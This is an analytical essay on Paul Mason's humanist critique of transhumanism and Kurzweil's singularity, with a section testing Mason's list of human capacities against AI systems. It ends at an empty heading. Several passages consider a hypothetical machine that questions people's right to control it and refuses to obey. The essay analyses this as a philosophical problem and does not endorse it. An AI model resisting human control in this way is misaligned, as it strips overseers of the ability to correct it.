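# Paul Mason's critique of transhumanism and the technological singularity

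## Who is Paul Mason, and what are the ideas he rejects?

Paul Mason (born 1960) is a left-wing British journalist and broadcaster. In *Clear Bright Future: A Radical Defence of the Human Being* (2019), he defends human beings, their universal rights and their power to change the world against the prospect that algorithms and artificial intelligence will replace them. His position conflicts with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. It also conflicts with forecasts of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that it changes human life beyond recognition. The best-known such forecast is by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

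Mason grew up in an English mining community. From 2001 he covered business and then economics for the BBC's current affairs programme *Newsnight*. He moved to *Channel 4 News* in 2013 and became its economics editor the following year. His book *PostCapitalism* was published in 2015, during the week of a standoff between the Greek government and the European Central Bank. His next assignment was the quarterly results of the supermarket chain Tesco. "I realised I couldn't go on doing that," he told The Beaver, a student newspaper at the London School of Economics, in *Paul Mason wants to Make Humanism Great Again*. He went freelance in 2016. Once a Trotskyist, he now calls himself a radical social democrat, meaning he thinks the state should support open-source production, peer-to-peer projects and a universal basic income as part of a long transition beyond the market economy. He still draws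 heavily on Marx, especially the early manuscripts about alienated labour.

Mason does not oppose technology itself. In *PostCapitalism* he argued that information technology has made possible a utopian socialism with little work and no scarcity. The Beaver's interviewer presents his 2019 book as partly a reply to critics who accused him of "cyborg socialism".

### What *Clear Bright Future* argues

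Jamie Maxwell, reviewing *Clear Bright Future* for the Scottish newspaper The Herald, counts four threats to humanity in the book: the advance of AI and the monopolies that run it, free-market economics and its "cult" of competition, the authoritarian right of Donald Trump and other strongmen, and academic postmodernism, which in Maxwell's summary has undermined public support for science and the Enlightenment. Maxwell remarks that this is a lot for one book, but Mason connects the four threats, which would otherwise look like an arbitrary list.

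In *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*, an extract from the book, Mason writes that corporations and governments can follow what people do through their phones, predict their next moves and influence them, while the people themselves have no right even to know about it. He places computers in a longer history of automation that includes windmills and cotton-spinning machines. For two hundred years, he argues, employers have moved workers "to the side" of the industrial process, turning them from controllers into observers and giving machines limited, temporary autonomy. Once machines can give themselves instructions, humanity might step aside for good. Mason calls the result machine control, meaning that algorithms or AI systems make decisions about people's lives that those people neither understand nor direct.

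Mason argues that free-market economics may have prepared people to accept machine control "sometime during the next 100 years". He asks his readers to imagine handing every important decision to a machine that thinks more logically than any person. He expects them to scorn the idea, and then he replaces the word "machine" with "market". For three decades, he argues, millions of people let the market shape their behaviour and overrule their democratic rights. In his interview with The Beaver, he adds that people learned to see themselves as financial entities with assets and liabilities, which his father's generation never had to do.

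In Mason's account, the authoritarian right comes next. After the free-market system broke down, racism, nationalism and misogyny replaced the lost faith in it, and the leaders who profit from them would gladly use machine control to stay rich and unaccountable. The left should be resisting, but according to Maxwell, Mason thinks decades of postmodern theory have made it unable to defend universal values or even empirical science. AI is one of four dangers, and it could make the other three permanent.

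Mason's remedy is a theory of human nature strong enough to resist these ideas. He calls his position radical humanism, and its core claim is that human beings share a capacity to change themselves and their world. The policies Maxwell reports are friendlier to technology than Mason's warnings might suggest. They include tougher regulation of the tech industry, but also faster automation of work and a basic income to separate people's livelihoods from their jobs.

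### Transhumanism in its own terms

In *Transhumanism*, an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, Farman (2022) traces the word "transhumanism" to a 1957 essay by the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley thought the human species could, if it wished, transcend itself through techniques of spiritual development. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who promoted cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), took up the term "transhuman" in 1972. A movement formed in California in the 1980s, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

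The philosopher Max More gave transhumanism its modern definition in 1990 and repeats it in the opening essay of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). Transhumanists want to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations", using science and technology guided by life-promoting values. More suggests two ways of reading the word. "Trans-humanism" emphasises the movement's roots in the Enlightenment, including its trust in reason and its insistence that people take charge of their own future. "Transhuman-ism" emphasises how the movement goes beyond humanism, which relied on education and culture to improve people, by proposing to alter their biology as well. For More, human nature is "just one point along an evolutionary pathway", and people owe it no loyalty. Those who changed enough would become posthuman. They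 would no longer face disease, ageing and inevitable death, they would think far better than anyone does now, and they could adjust their emotions to feel, for example, more joy and less anger.

The movement's shared statement of aims, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), is more cautious in tone. The organisation Humanity+ adopted it in 2009 after several revisions. It lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth as things to overcome. It favours giving individuals wide personal choice over the means, which might include aids to memory and concentration, therapies to extend life, reproductive technologies or cryonics. Transhumanists often call the freedom to alter one's own body morphological freedom. In an essay that More and Vita-More reprint, Anders Sandberg defends it as a negative right, meaning that others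 may not stop people from modifying their own bodies but need not help them.

Transhumanists do not promise that any of this will go well. Baily and colleagues write that humanity could lose most or all of what it values through misuse of new technology, that "not all change is progress", and that reducing existential risks deserves urgent and heavy funding. Max More holds that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable. Transhumanists also differ in their politics. Farman finds free-market libertarians dominant in Silicon Valley, but also describes a socially progressive wing around the sociologist James Hughes, and some anarchists.

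According to More, most transhumanists are functionalists about the mind. They hold that a belief or a desire is defined by its causal role, which is how it connects perceptions, other mental states and behaviour. On this view, the material a mind is made of is secondary. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with synthetic parts that did the same job, the same mind and personality might well persist with no biological brain left. Accepting this makes it much easier to imagine people merging with machines.

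### Kurzweil's singularity, step by step

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, such as 1/*x* at *x* = 0, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly applied the word to history, saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now usually call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task.

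*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) quotes both men and defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil's argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of a technology provides better tools for designing the next, and as the technology becomes cheaper it attracts more money, so progress is exponential, while most people expect it to be linear. He illustrates the mistake with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees no danger when they cover less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings increase them 128-fold and they cover the lake.

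In Kurzweil's models, the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured in years of progress at the year 2000 rate, the 1990s count as ten years, the 1980s as five, the 1970s as two and a half, and the whole twentieth century as about twenty. The decades of the twenty-first century count as 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Kurzweil therefore says that the twenty-first century will see something like 20,000 years of progress, a thousand times as much as the twentieth.

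Computing improves even faster. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that the computing power available at a given price doubled about every year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and calculates that a dollar buys roughly 11,200 times as much computation as it did in 2005.

The next step in Kurzweil's forecast is human-level AI. In a set of questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that matching the whole brain's functions takes about 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) calculations per second, which he expected supercomputers to reach around 2010 and a thousand-dollar machine by 2020. He expected brain scanning, which he also saw improving exponentially, to supply the software, with workable models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, he predicted, a computer would pass the Turing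 test, meaning that judges conversing by text with the machine and with people could not tell which was which. He had already given the date as 2029 in a 1999 book. He repeated it in 2024, and in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) he gave the same year for artificial general intelligence, a computer that can do anything a human can, adding that it would probably come sooner.

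Machines at that level would keep improving, because they would have access to their own designs and could revise them in cycles too fast for an unaided person to follow. Kurzweil's publisher, summarising *The Singularity is Nearer*, places superintelligence in the 2030s.

Kurzweil differs from Good in predicting that people will next merge with the machines. In 2005 he described billions of nanobots, or microscopic robots, working inside the brain's capillaries. In 2024 he emphasizes a link between cloud computing and the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that he credits with abstract thought. He expects this link in the 2030s. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 the expansion would reach many millions-fold. That is the singularity, and both books give the same date for it.

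Kurzweil's wording has changed a little, though. In the questions and answers on the first book, he calls the merger of people and machines "just the precursor" and uses "singularity" only for the point when unenhanced humans can no longer keep up with technical progress. In the second book, he says the expansion of the mind through merger "is what I mean by the Singularity". Either way, he denies that humanity loses out. He sees AI becoming an extension of people instead of their competitor, and even writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological".

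Longer life is part of the same programme. On Science Friday, he estimated that medical progress currently gives back about four months of life expectancy for every year a person lives. He expects it to give back a full year sometime between 2029 and 2035, a threshold he calls longevity escape velocity. Reaching it would not guarantee immortality, since people could still die in accidents.

Kurzweil's forecast and the transhumanist programme overlap heavily, but a person can accept one without the other. Someone might want a sharper memory and fifty more years of health but find Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity absurd. Good's intelligence explosion could also happen in a world where no humans had enhanced their bodies or minds.

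### Transhumanism, posthumanism and anti-humanism

Posthumanism, which is distinct from transhumanism, is an academic current whose adherents deny that human beings have a special, central place among animals, machines and things. Farman describes two complaints behind it. Some critics of humanism pointed out that its supposedly universal human being had in practice left out women, enslaved Africans and colonised peoples. Others blamed the belief that humans stand apart from nature for the over-exploitation of nature. Posthumanist scholars therefore treat people as one product among others of forces and relations that people cannot master. More and Vita-More note that readers often confuse or even equate posthumanism with transhumanism, and the shared word "posthuman" adds to the confusion. More uses it to mean a future being with far greater powers than ours, whereas posthumanists propose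 a different way of looking at the people who already exist.

Whether transhumanists are humanists is harder to settle. Farman reports that some analysts call transhumanism "humanism on steroids" because its adherents want more of the reason and mastery that humanists prized. But Farman also thinks transhumanists break with humanism when they look forward to machine intelligence making humans obsolete, and counts Kurzweil among those who do. Kurzweil would dispute that description, since he wrote in 2005 that biological intelligence would continue, though no longer at the top.

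Since the 1960s, philosophers have associated the term anti-humanism mainly with Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault. Mason uses it more loosely, for any doctrine that denies human nature, human agency (the power to act on one's own choices) or the special worth of human beings. In the extract from his book, he describes a consensus running from Silicon Valley to the headquarters of the Chinese Communist Party that there is no such thing as human nature, no logical basis for privileging humans over machines and no rationale for universal rights. He accuses the academic left of anti-humanism and calls free-market ideology the gateway drug to it. He does not mention transhumanists or Kurzweil there, so how far the term covers them depends on what they believe. Posthumanists fit it easily, because they deny humans a privileged place. Transhumanists fit it only in part. Max More gives human nature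 no authority, and Baily and colleagues want to promote the well-being of future artificial intellects as well as humans. But Baily and colleagues also call for respect for individual rights and the dignity of all people, and More traces his philosophy to the same Enlightenment that Mason wants to rescue.

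## Why does Mason reject transhumanism and the singularity?

Mason usually aims at a wider target than Kurzweil. In Big Issue North's *Paul Mason* (2019), an interview about the book, he attacks "Silicon Valley anti-humanism", and elsewhere he complains about neuroscientists, philosophers and people who worship machines. Farman's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology links many powerful people at companies such as Google, PayPal and SpaceX with transhumanism. But plenty of people in Silicon Valley have no interest in the movement, and Mason's remarks about them apply to Kurzweil only where Kurzweil holds the view Mason is attacking.

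The idea of a singularity combines three claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others. The first is a forecast that superintelligence is coming. The second is a metaphysical claim that minds, and perhaps the whole universe, are fundamentally computation. The third is a value judgement that it would be progress for something cleverer to supersede us. Mason largely grants the forecast and attacks the other two.

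### A forecast he mostly shares

In *Popular Front 2.0*, a 2019 interview with Brooks for The Quietus, Mason said that before the century ends some machine will be intelligent enough to ask people, "on what basis do you demand the right to control me?" He fears that people who no longer understand the world or hope to improve it will answer, "well, we see your point".

Any chatbot can already produce that sentence, so Mason seems to mean a machine whose question people could not dismiss. Maxwell quotes a phrase from the book that comes closer to superintelligence, about software able to pose questions that people "may not even be able to formulate". In the introduction to the German edition, *Klare, lichte Zukunft*, Mason puts much the same challenge to his readers, asking whether they will accept or resist control by machines, and then on what grounds they would defend human rights against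 the logic of the machine.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate in 2010, but some independent estimates were much lower.

Both of Kurzweil's dates fit Mason's "this century", so pointing out how fast AI is improving doesn't refute Mason. The earlier date, 2029, does conflict with the order of his political plan. He told Brooks that younger people must put their plans on hold to defeat the far right, and that "Act 2", when the left's own solutions are tested, begins only after that. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, the machine could arrive before Act 2 begins.

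### Demystifying the machine

Mason calls the metaphysics mysticism. Anderson, in *Paul Mason's Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, quotes Mason's book on "mysticism about machines" and on a "new mysticism of science" that Mason considers one of the strongest supports of anti-humanism. Maxwell summarises the same theme as a mystic belief in the power of digital information.

The comparison with magic and religion has some merit. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil's lectures still quote from science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, which contains the line "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". A reviewer of *The Singularity Is Near* in The New York Review of Books also finds clear affinities between Kurzweil's ideas and religious ones, though Kurzweil thinks science inspired his. The resemblance doesn't show that Kurzweil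 is wrong, however, since medicine eventually provided some of the cures people had long prayed for.

Mason's alternative is to describe machines so plainly that nobody is tempted to worship them. One chapter title in the German edition translates as "Demystifying the machines", and Mason set out the argument in an interview on the podcast Talking Politics. He starts with Galileo, who showed that machines transform energy. A lever lets one person raise a heavy stone, but they must push the long end much further than the stone rises, so the lever adds no work of its own. Mason takes from Adam Smith the idea that labour creates the value of what a factory makes. Mason himself adds that computers transform information and we decide what they do.

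In the extract from the book, Mason defines an algorithm as instructions for solving a problem, "devised by a human and written down". His example is passport control, where an officer lets a traveller through if their fingerprints match the ones on file and asks more questions if they don't. A computer program carries out the same kind of instructions without a person. In the P2P Foundation's *Radical Humanism and Anthromodernism for the 21st Century*, an admiring reviewer says that Mason bases a materialist theory of information on modern science and Marx's version of the labour theory of value, and uses it against the "digital idealism" of tech companies that imagine themselves above earthly concerns.

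Building a machine doesn't show that we can control it, since I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would also begin with a machine that people built. The passport example also fits today's AI badly, because nobody writes down the instructions that a large language model follows. Engineers choose the training data and a way of scoring the results, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve, so the engineers don't directly decide what the system will do. Big Issue North's interviewer, setting out Mason's case, mentions that AI is coming to work in ways its own engineers don't fully understand.

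Adam Smith's labour theory of value doesn't guarantee that humans will control machines either. Most economists now reject the theory, but even if it is true, creating something doesn't mean controlling it. Marx held that workers created the value in a Victorian cotton mill, but he never thought that this put them in charge of it. Mason himself says that people made the market and let it run their lives. He also warns that humanity could lose control of information machines altogether, which would make no sense if "we decide what they do" were a guarantee.

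The argument works better as a point about responsibility. If a computer refuses someone a loan, people are responsible for the decision, because they chose to build the system, set its goal and obey it. This is a useful reply to anyone who treats a machine's output as beyond question, but it would not protect anyone from a machine that its makers can no longer control.

It also does little to challenge the computational theory of the mind. The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all* quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who insisted that the brain was "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". Minsky could fairly call this the least mystical view available, since it explains thought without a soul or any special property of living tissue. A functionalist could accept everything Mason takes from Galileo and add that brains also transform energy and information.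 Mason therefore needs his theory of human nature to explain what people have that a machine could not have.

### Fatalism and free will

Mason objects to the computational picture partly because he thinks it leads people who believe it into what he calls fatalism. Beatty Garcia's *The Last Optimist of the British Left*, a 2019 interview for the magazine 032c, describes this as a state of mind in which "people can't imagine their own actions producing better outcomes". According to Beatty Garcia, Mason's work traces fatalism to the structuralist Marxism of Louis Althusser, the idea that history ended with free-market democracy, and neuroscientists' claims that the brain settles our choices for us. Big Issue North reports that Mason also finds fatalism in *Game of Thrones*, which his book treats as the latest mass entertainment to show human beings as playthings of the gods.

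Anderson quotes the passage where Mason connects fatalism with AI. Mason reports that some people conclude that human freedom is already limited and that once computers become more powerful than our brains "free will is going to become impossible". He is right to distrust this argument. No computer can take free will away if it is an illusion, and if it is real, a machine doesn't abolish it merely by being cleverer than us, any more than a chess engine stops a person from choosing a move. A machine could reduce someone's freedom by predicting and steering their choices without their knowledge, but that danger depends on who uses the machine and what the law allows.

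Mason proposes practice as the cure. He told Beatty Garcia about a 2019 protest against Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament, when he and thousands of others were packed onto a pavement beside College Green, a large field the authorities had reserved for broadcasters. The protesters lifted the barriers and walked in. Mason, a veteran of such events, could feel many of them suddenly realise that they could do this and that the police wouldn't stop them.

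The story of the protesters is a good one about political hopelessness, but it has no bearing on the neuroscience. A determinist would say that their decision had causes, as every decision does, and that it still moved the barriers. Many philosophers think free will and determinism are compatible for roughly this reason. Mason confuses the belief that our choices have causes with the belief that they make no difference, and only the second is fatalism in his sense.

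Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his fixed dates can make him sound like a fatalist, and people who think the singularity will arrive whatever they do have little reason to argue about it. But he doesn't say that everything will take care of itself. David Honigmann, reviewing *The Singularity Is Nearer* for The Spectator, notes that Kurzweil discusses nuclear war, new biological threats, runaway nanotechnology and rogue AI, and calls himself only "cautiously optimistic". Max More, a transhumanist, denies outright that progress is inevitable.

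Mason has some hope for people born into a world of algorithms. He told Brooks that until about 1776, almost every generation grew up in a society where everything seemed fixed in advance, yet the human spark survived. Factory workers were also harshly controlled at first, but he says skilled workers controlled the factories by 1880 and kept that control until about the 1970s. He fears losing the culture of rebellion, which for him includes both the Enlightenment and punk rock.

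### Would it be progress for machines to supersede us?

In the extract, Mason complains that both the alt-right and the academic left have absorbed the idea that "humanity is already over". He told Huck, in *Paul Mason on robots, revolt & why capitalism is fucked*, that he wrote the book to defend "the primacy of human beings over machines".

Some people do hold the view Mason opposes. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and urges a new humanism to stop them. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026), who once spent ten years in a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, accuses journalists of overlooking the cluster's connections to "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism". Both labels come from opponents, so they are a poor guide to how many people hold the view. Kurzweil, by contrast, wants people to merge with machines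 and insists that the result will still be human, so he would say that nothing supersedes us. Mason's objection applies to him only if the merged being has lost whatever made people worth defending.

In the book, Mason aims much of this criticism at academics. Anderson says Mason criticises posthumanist theory, including Donna Haraway's idea that we are already cyborgs, and asks readers to answer the question "are we already post-human?" with a conscious no. The speaker in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026) gives an obvious reply, that "we're all already transhuman in some sense" because our species has always evolved and augmented itself. This is a weaker objection to Mason, who thinks the human essence is to change ourselves, than to humanists who define people by a list of fixed traits. Mason can accept every augmentation so far and still call the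 result human.

Mason also traces how the left stopped defending humanity. According to the P2P Foundation's reviewer, Althusser described history as a "process without a subject", a phrase Mason thinks could accurately be replaced with "machine". Michel Foucault and Jean Baudrillard then rejected the idea that people can know the world, and posthumanists no longer treated humans as separate from technology and nature. Mason told Big Issue North that anyone who defends human nature, truth and the scientific method in a humanities department will hear that "there is no human race, we are machines".

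That is a caricature, and the P2P Foundation's reviewer, who shares most of Mason's politics, objects to part of the history. Mason treats recent "new materialists" and "speculative realists", who put people and objects on the same footing, as the latest stage of postmodernism. The reviewer agrees that most of them are anti-humanists but points out that they openly oppose postmodernism, and would treat them as allies against relativism. Mason also relies on Foucault himself, so he can't simply treat Foucault as part of the problem. He told Brooks that the market had hollowed people out and made them what Foucault predicted, "eminently governable".

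The history also doesn't explain Silicon Valley, since Minsky's view of the brain as a computer didn't depend on Althusser. Mason's more defensible claim is that theories like Althusser's weakened potential resistance, because people who think universal human rights have no foundation have little basis for objecting when a corporation or a government ignores them.

### Nietzsche and the superman

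Mason makes his charge most sharply in the 032c interview with Beatty Garcia, where he says the utopias of Silicon Valley are "hyper-individualized" and tend towards an anti-humanism with two aspects. One is "machine worship", by which he means belittling all humans in relation to all machines. The other is a "man-superman break", a split between people who have recognised their own power and the rest, whom they regard as inferior. He called this "profoundly Nietzschean".

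The two aspects conflict, because if every machine outranks every human, even the superman is inferior to machines. They are compatible only if the superior people own the machines or merge with them. Kurzweil predicts that humans and machines will merge.

According to the P2P Foundation's reviewer, Mason's book presents Friedrich Nietzsche as the godfather of anti-humanism on the right, as Althusser is on the left. Mason reads Nietzsche as taking hierarchy for granted and treating the pursuit of equality as decadence. Paraphrasing the Marxist critic György Lukács, he says Nietzsche's genius was to supply a pessimism that each generation of rebels who despise the working class could rediscover as if it were new.

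Some people in the technology industry fit the description. Arena's *From Cyber-Meadow to Gaming Brains* says the man it credits with creating PayPal wanted a transcendental transformation of humanity and saw the Californian culture around him as an example of Nietzsche's "slave morality". But he is one man, and the transhumanist movement also includes James Hughes's progressive wing.

The philosopher Stefan Sorgner, a transhumanist, accepts the debt to Nietzsche but rejects the caricature. Many readers of Nietzsche take the overhuman to be someone who overcomes their own limits and creates their own values, without needing to rule anyone else. On that reading, a transhumanist can admire Nietzsche and still want everyone to have the same opportunities. Kurzweil says he wants this, and Honigmann quotes him hoping for a world where "the powers of AI are equally distributed", but objects that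 Kurzweil is "a master of all sciences except politics".

Honigmann's objection supports Mason's case better than Nietzsche does. A society could split into enhanced and unenhanced people without anyone intending it, because enhancement is expensive. Sandberg's morphological freedom would not prevent this, because it obliges nobody to help. A cleaner and a billionaire would have an equal right to a treatment that only the billionaire could afford. Mason needs to show only that transhumanists have no plan for sharing the benefits, not that they despise ordinary people. The libertarians among them have no such plan, but Hughes does.

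### Marxists who want both

Other Marxists think Mason's own tradition points towards transhumanism. The journal *New Proposals* has devoted a special issue to writers who want to combine Marxism and transhumanism. An earlier Marxist, the British scientist J. D. Bernal, imagined in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* humans giving up solid bodies to become "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation", and perhaps eventually light. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books treats the book as in many ways a precursor of *The Singularity Is Near*. Even Leon Trotsky, whose words gave Mason his title, predicted in *Literature and Revolution* (1924) that people under communism would remake their own bodies and create a higher type of human, "if you please, a superman".

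These writers raise a problem for Mason that Kurzweil doesn't. If the human essence is to change ourselves, and if people should take control of the technology that shapes their lives, it is hard to see why they should stop at their own biology. Mason could reply that people who altered their bodies together, by choices they understood and could reverse, would still be acting as human beings in his sense, while people who accepted an implant because an employer or an algorithm left them no alternative would not. That reply would permit much of what transhumanists want. It would still rule out Bernal's beings of light if consciousness vanished along the way, as Bernal thought possible, because nobody would be left to choose anything.

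## What does Mason think separates human beings from intelligent machines?

In an interview for The Irish Times' *Paul Mason the manifesto of a Marxist snowflake*, Mason says his main enemy among writers of "airport books" is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, because Harari claims that we are "already algorithms". To answer Harari, Mason has to name something that people have and algorithms lack. On page 138 of *Clear Bright Future* he lists the capacities he considers unique to human beings. The P2P Foundation's reviewer gives the fullest account of the list, partly in paraphrase and partly in Mason's words:

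- People go on learning all their lives.
- They develop a self-conscious identity.
- They do logic in their heads and teach each other to reason, which Mason defines as making "conscious, reversible choices between two or more actions".
- They picture a thing before they make it, and they invent tools for the job.
- They use complex spoken and written languages, which they can alter at will, to pretend, to speculate and to "imagine how the world might be different".
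- They live in ordered groups, as chimpanzees and baboons do, but they can deliberately change the hierarchy or "even reject hierarchy entirely".

Mason gives journalists a shorter list. In *If Brexit’s the worst thing that happens to Britain, I’ll be relieved*, the second half of his interview with the student newspaper The Beaver, he says people evolved "by complete accident" to be "engineers, imagineers, linguists, co-operators". He supports the list with Marx's early writings and modern research on how children and apes cooperate.

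### Marx's species-being

Anderson points out that most of the list can be found in Marx. In *Capital*, for example, Marx wrote that even a bad architect has one advantage over the best bee, because the architect pictures the building before starting to build.

The theory behind the list is older than *Capital*. Species-being is the young Marx's term for humans as social creatures who consciously make their own way of life. In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, as translated in the *Karl Marx Frederick Engels Collected Works*, he writes that "free conscious activity constitutes the species-character of man". He thought that an animal simply does what keeps it alive, while a person can stand back from their work, ask what it is for and do it differently. He argued that wage labour wastes this ability by turning work into a mere means of staying alive, and that the worker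 "sinks to the level of a commodity".

Mason came to these manuscripts partly through Raya Dunayevskaya, Leon Trotsky's secretary, who later translated them. *Why Marx is more relevant than ever in the age of automation* (Mason, 2018) begins with a 1937 snapshot of her listening to Trotsky in Frida Kahlo's house. Mason told Brooks that species-beings "are born to collaborate". The printed interview dates Marx's idea to 1884, which is after Marx's death. Even a hostile critic, in The American Interest's *Contemporary Marxism a flag without an army* (2019), thinks Mason follows Marx fairly accurately here, and describes a species-being as a creature that works for others it may never meet.

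Mason believes in a human essence that allows for change. Evolution produced language and culture, and people have been altering both ever since, so "human nature includes both biology and history". He can therefore believe in human nature without agreeing with conservatives who use it to argue that inequality is permanent.

### Tomasello's children and chimpanzees

Marx made his claim without experimental evidence, fifteen years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Mason draws modern evidence from the American psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares young children with great apes. According to the P2P Foundation's reviewer, Mason takes from Tomasello the idea that people produce language and culture more as "a way of organizing collaboration" than to pass on knowledge.

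Tomasello's review *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* describes a comparison by Hamann and colleagues. Pairs of children and pairs of chimpanzees worked together to get food, but one partner ended up with most of it. The children who got more handed over just enough to make the shares equal, but the chimpanzees who got more did not.

Tomasello also worked on an experiment with three-year-olds, reported in *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*. Eighteen children worked jointly with a puppet and eighteen worked separately from it. The puppet then failed to do its share of the tidying up, and each child divided seven stickers between themselves and the puppet. Children who had worked separately kept 4.9 stickers on average, significantly more than half. Those who had worked jointly kept 4.1, which was not significantly different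 from half. The researchers concluded that joint work led children to share equally even with a lazy partner.

Their data support that conclusion only weakly, because the difference between the two groups was not significant when the researchers compared them directly (*p* = 0.14). If joint work made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven. The experiment fits Mason's view that people are born to collaborate, but three-year-olds may just be fairly generous to puppets.

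The evidence on apes is more mixed than a sharp line between them and us would suggest. John, Duguid and colleagues (2019), in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, tested chimpanzees in groups of three. Standing close to the chimpanzee that held the food affected how much another animal obtained from it, but having helped to get the food did not. In another study, *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task*, only 4 of 53 chimpanzee pairs shared a single pile of food after cooperating to get it, compared with 2 of 9 bonobo pairs.

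In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, critics of Tomasello conclude that human cooperation differs from that of apes in degree. They note that chimpanzees beg mainly from animals they are close to, so experimenters who choose the pairs may see less sharing than normal. Chimpanzees also sometimes refuse to take part when a partner gets a better reward.

Apes and people still coordinate very differently. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes a test in which two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. Going for the bananas meant losing the raisins, and the test modelled a situation where each animal needs the other to come too. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, the chimpanzees never called or gestured before setting off, though children in the same situation often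 did.

These experiments concern motives as well as intelligence. Dividing seven stickers takes almost no skill, and any computer could do it on request, but the children shared without being made to. This may support Mason's distinction between humans and machines better than his list does, because a machine can match a person's skill without caring about anyone. But The American Interest's reviewer complains that Mason takes from Aristotle the idea that humans are social and leaves out the political animal, who also quarrels with others and tries to dominate them.

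### The list against the AI of late 2026

Marx compared people with animals, and Tomasello compares children with apes. Mason's list therefore distinguishes people from other living things. Machines might have the same traits, so he needs a further argument to exclude them.

Machines have gone furthest in reasoning and logic. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). An operator is a rule that turns each point of a space into another point, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space inside the whole one that the rule never leads out of. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex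 Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the trivial ones, zero and the whole space. One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument, which shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This result is also relevant to Mason's point about imagining a thing before making it. Building a counterexample requires working out what properties it needs and then finding a construction that has them, much as Marx's architect plans a building. AI agents also write their own software tools, and language models can invent languages and describe societies that have never existed. Machines now perform as well as people at much of the reasoning, making and language use that Mason describes.

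Lifelong learning is a partial exception. Engineers now usually train a language model and then freeze its internal numbers before releasing it. The model can keep notes and use what someone told it earlier, but it doesn't develop through experience the way a child does unless engineers train it again. Companies could build these systems differently.

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested for simpler failures in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Mason lists what separates people from apes, so his list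 leaves out abilities such as visual perception, which apes also have but at which people still beat machines.

Self-consciousness is harder to judge. A chatbot can talk about itself fluently, but it learned to do so from human writing, so its words are poor evidence that it experiences anything. The same doubt applies to Mason's definition of reasoning. A program makes a reversible choice when it tries a step in a proof, reaches a dead end and goes back, but nobody has shown that the choice is conscious.

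The American Interest's reviewer raises a difficulty for Mason, though for religious reasons he would reject. The reviewer says that materialists, when asked what thinking is, can only talk about "brain wiring", which doesn't explain what a thought is. Mason is an atheist who believes that consciousness evolved. Without an explanation of how matter became conscious in brains, he can't show that it could never become conscious in computers. Defenders of conscious machines lack that explanation too, so the question remains open.

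Changing or rejecting hierarchies has more to do with social history than with skill. People have abolished slavery, overthrown kings and won votes for women, and test scores are a poor way to describe such changes. AI systems have no comparable history of changing a society they belong to. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that calling AI "superhuman" erases what is most important about being human. Mason could say much the same about comparing people and machines one task at a time.

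But this capacity creates another problem for Mason. A machine that seriously asked people to justify their control over it would be questioning a hierarchy in which it was at the bottom. If it then refused to obey, it would be doing what Mason considers distinctively human. He therefore can't rely on this capacity to separate humans from machines in the situation he is preparing his readers for.

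### Isn't enhancement just self-change?

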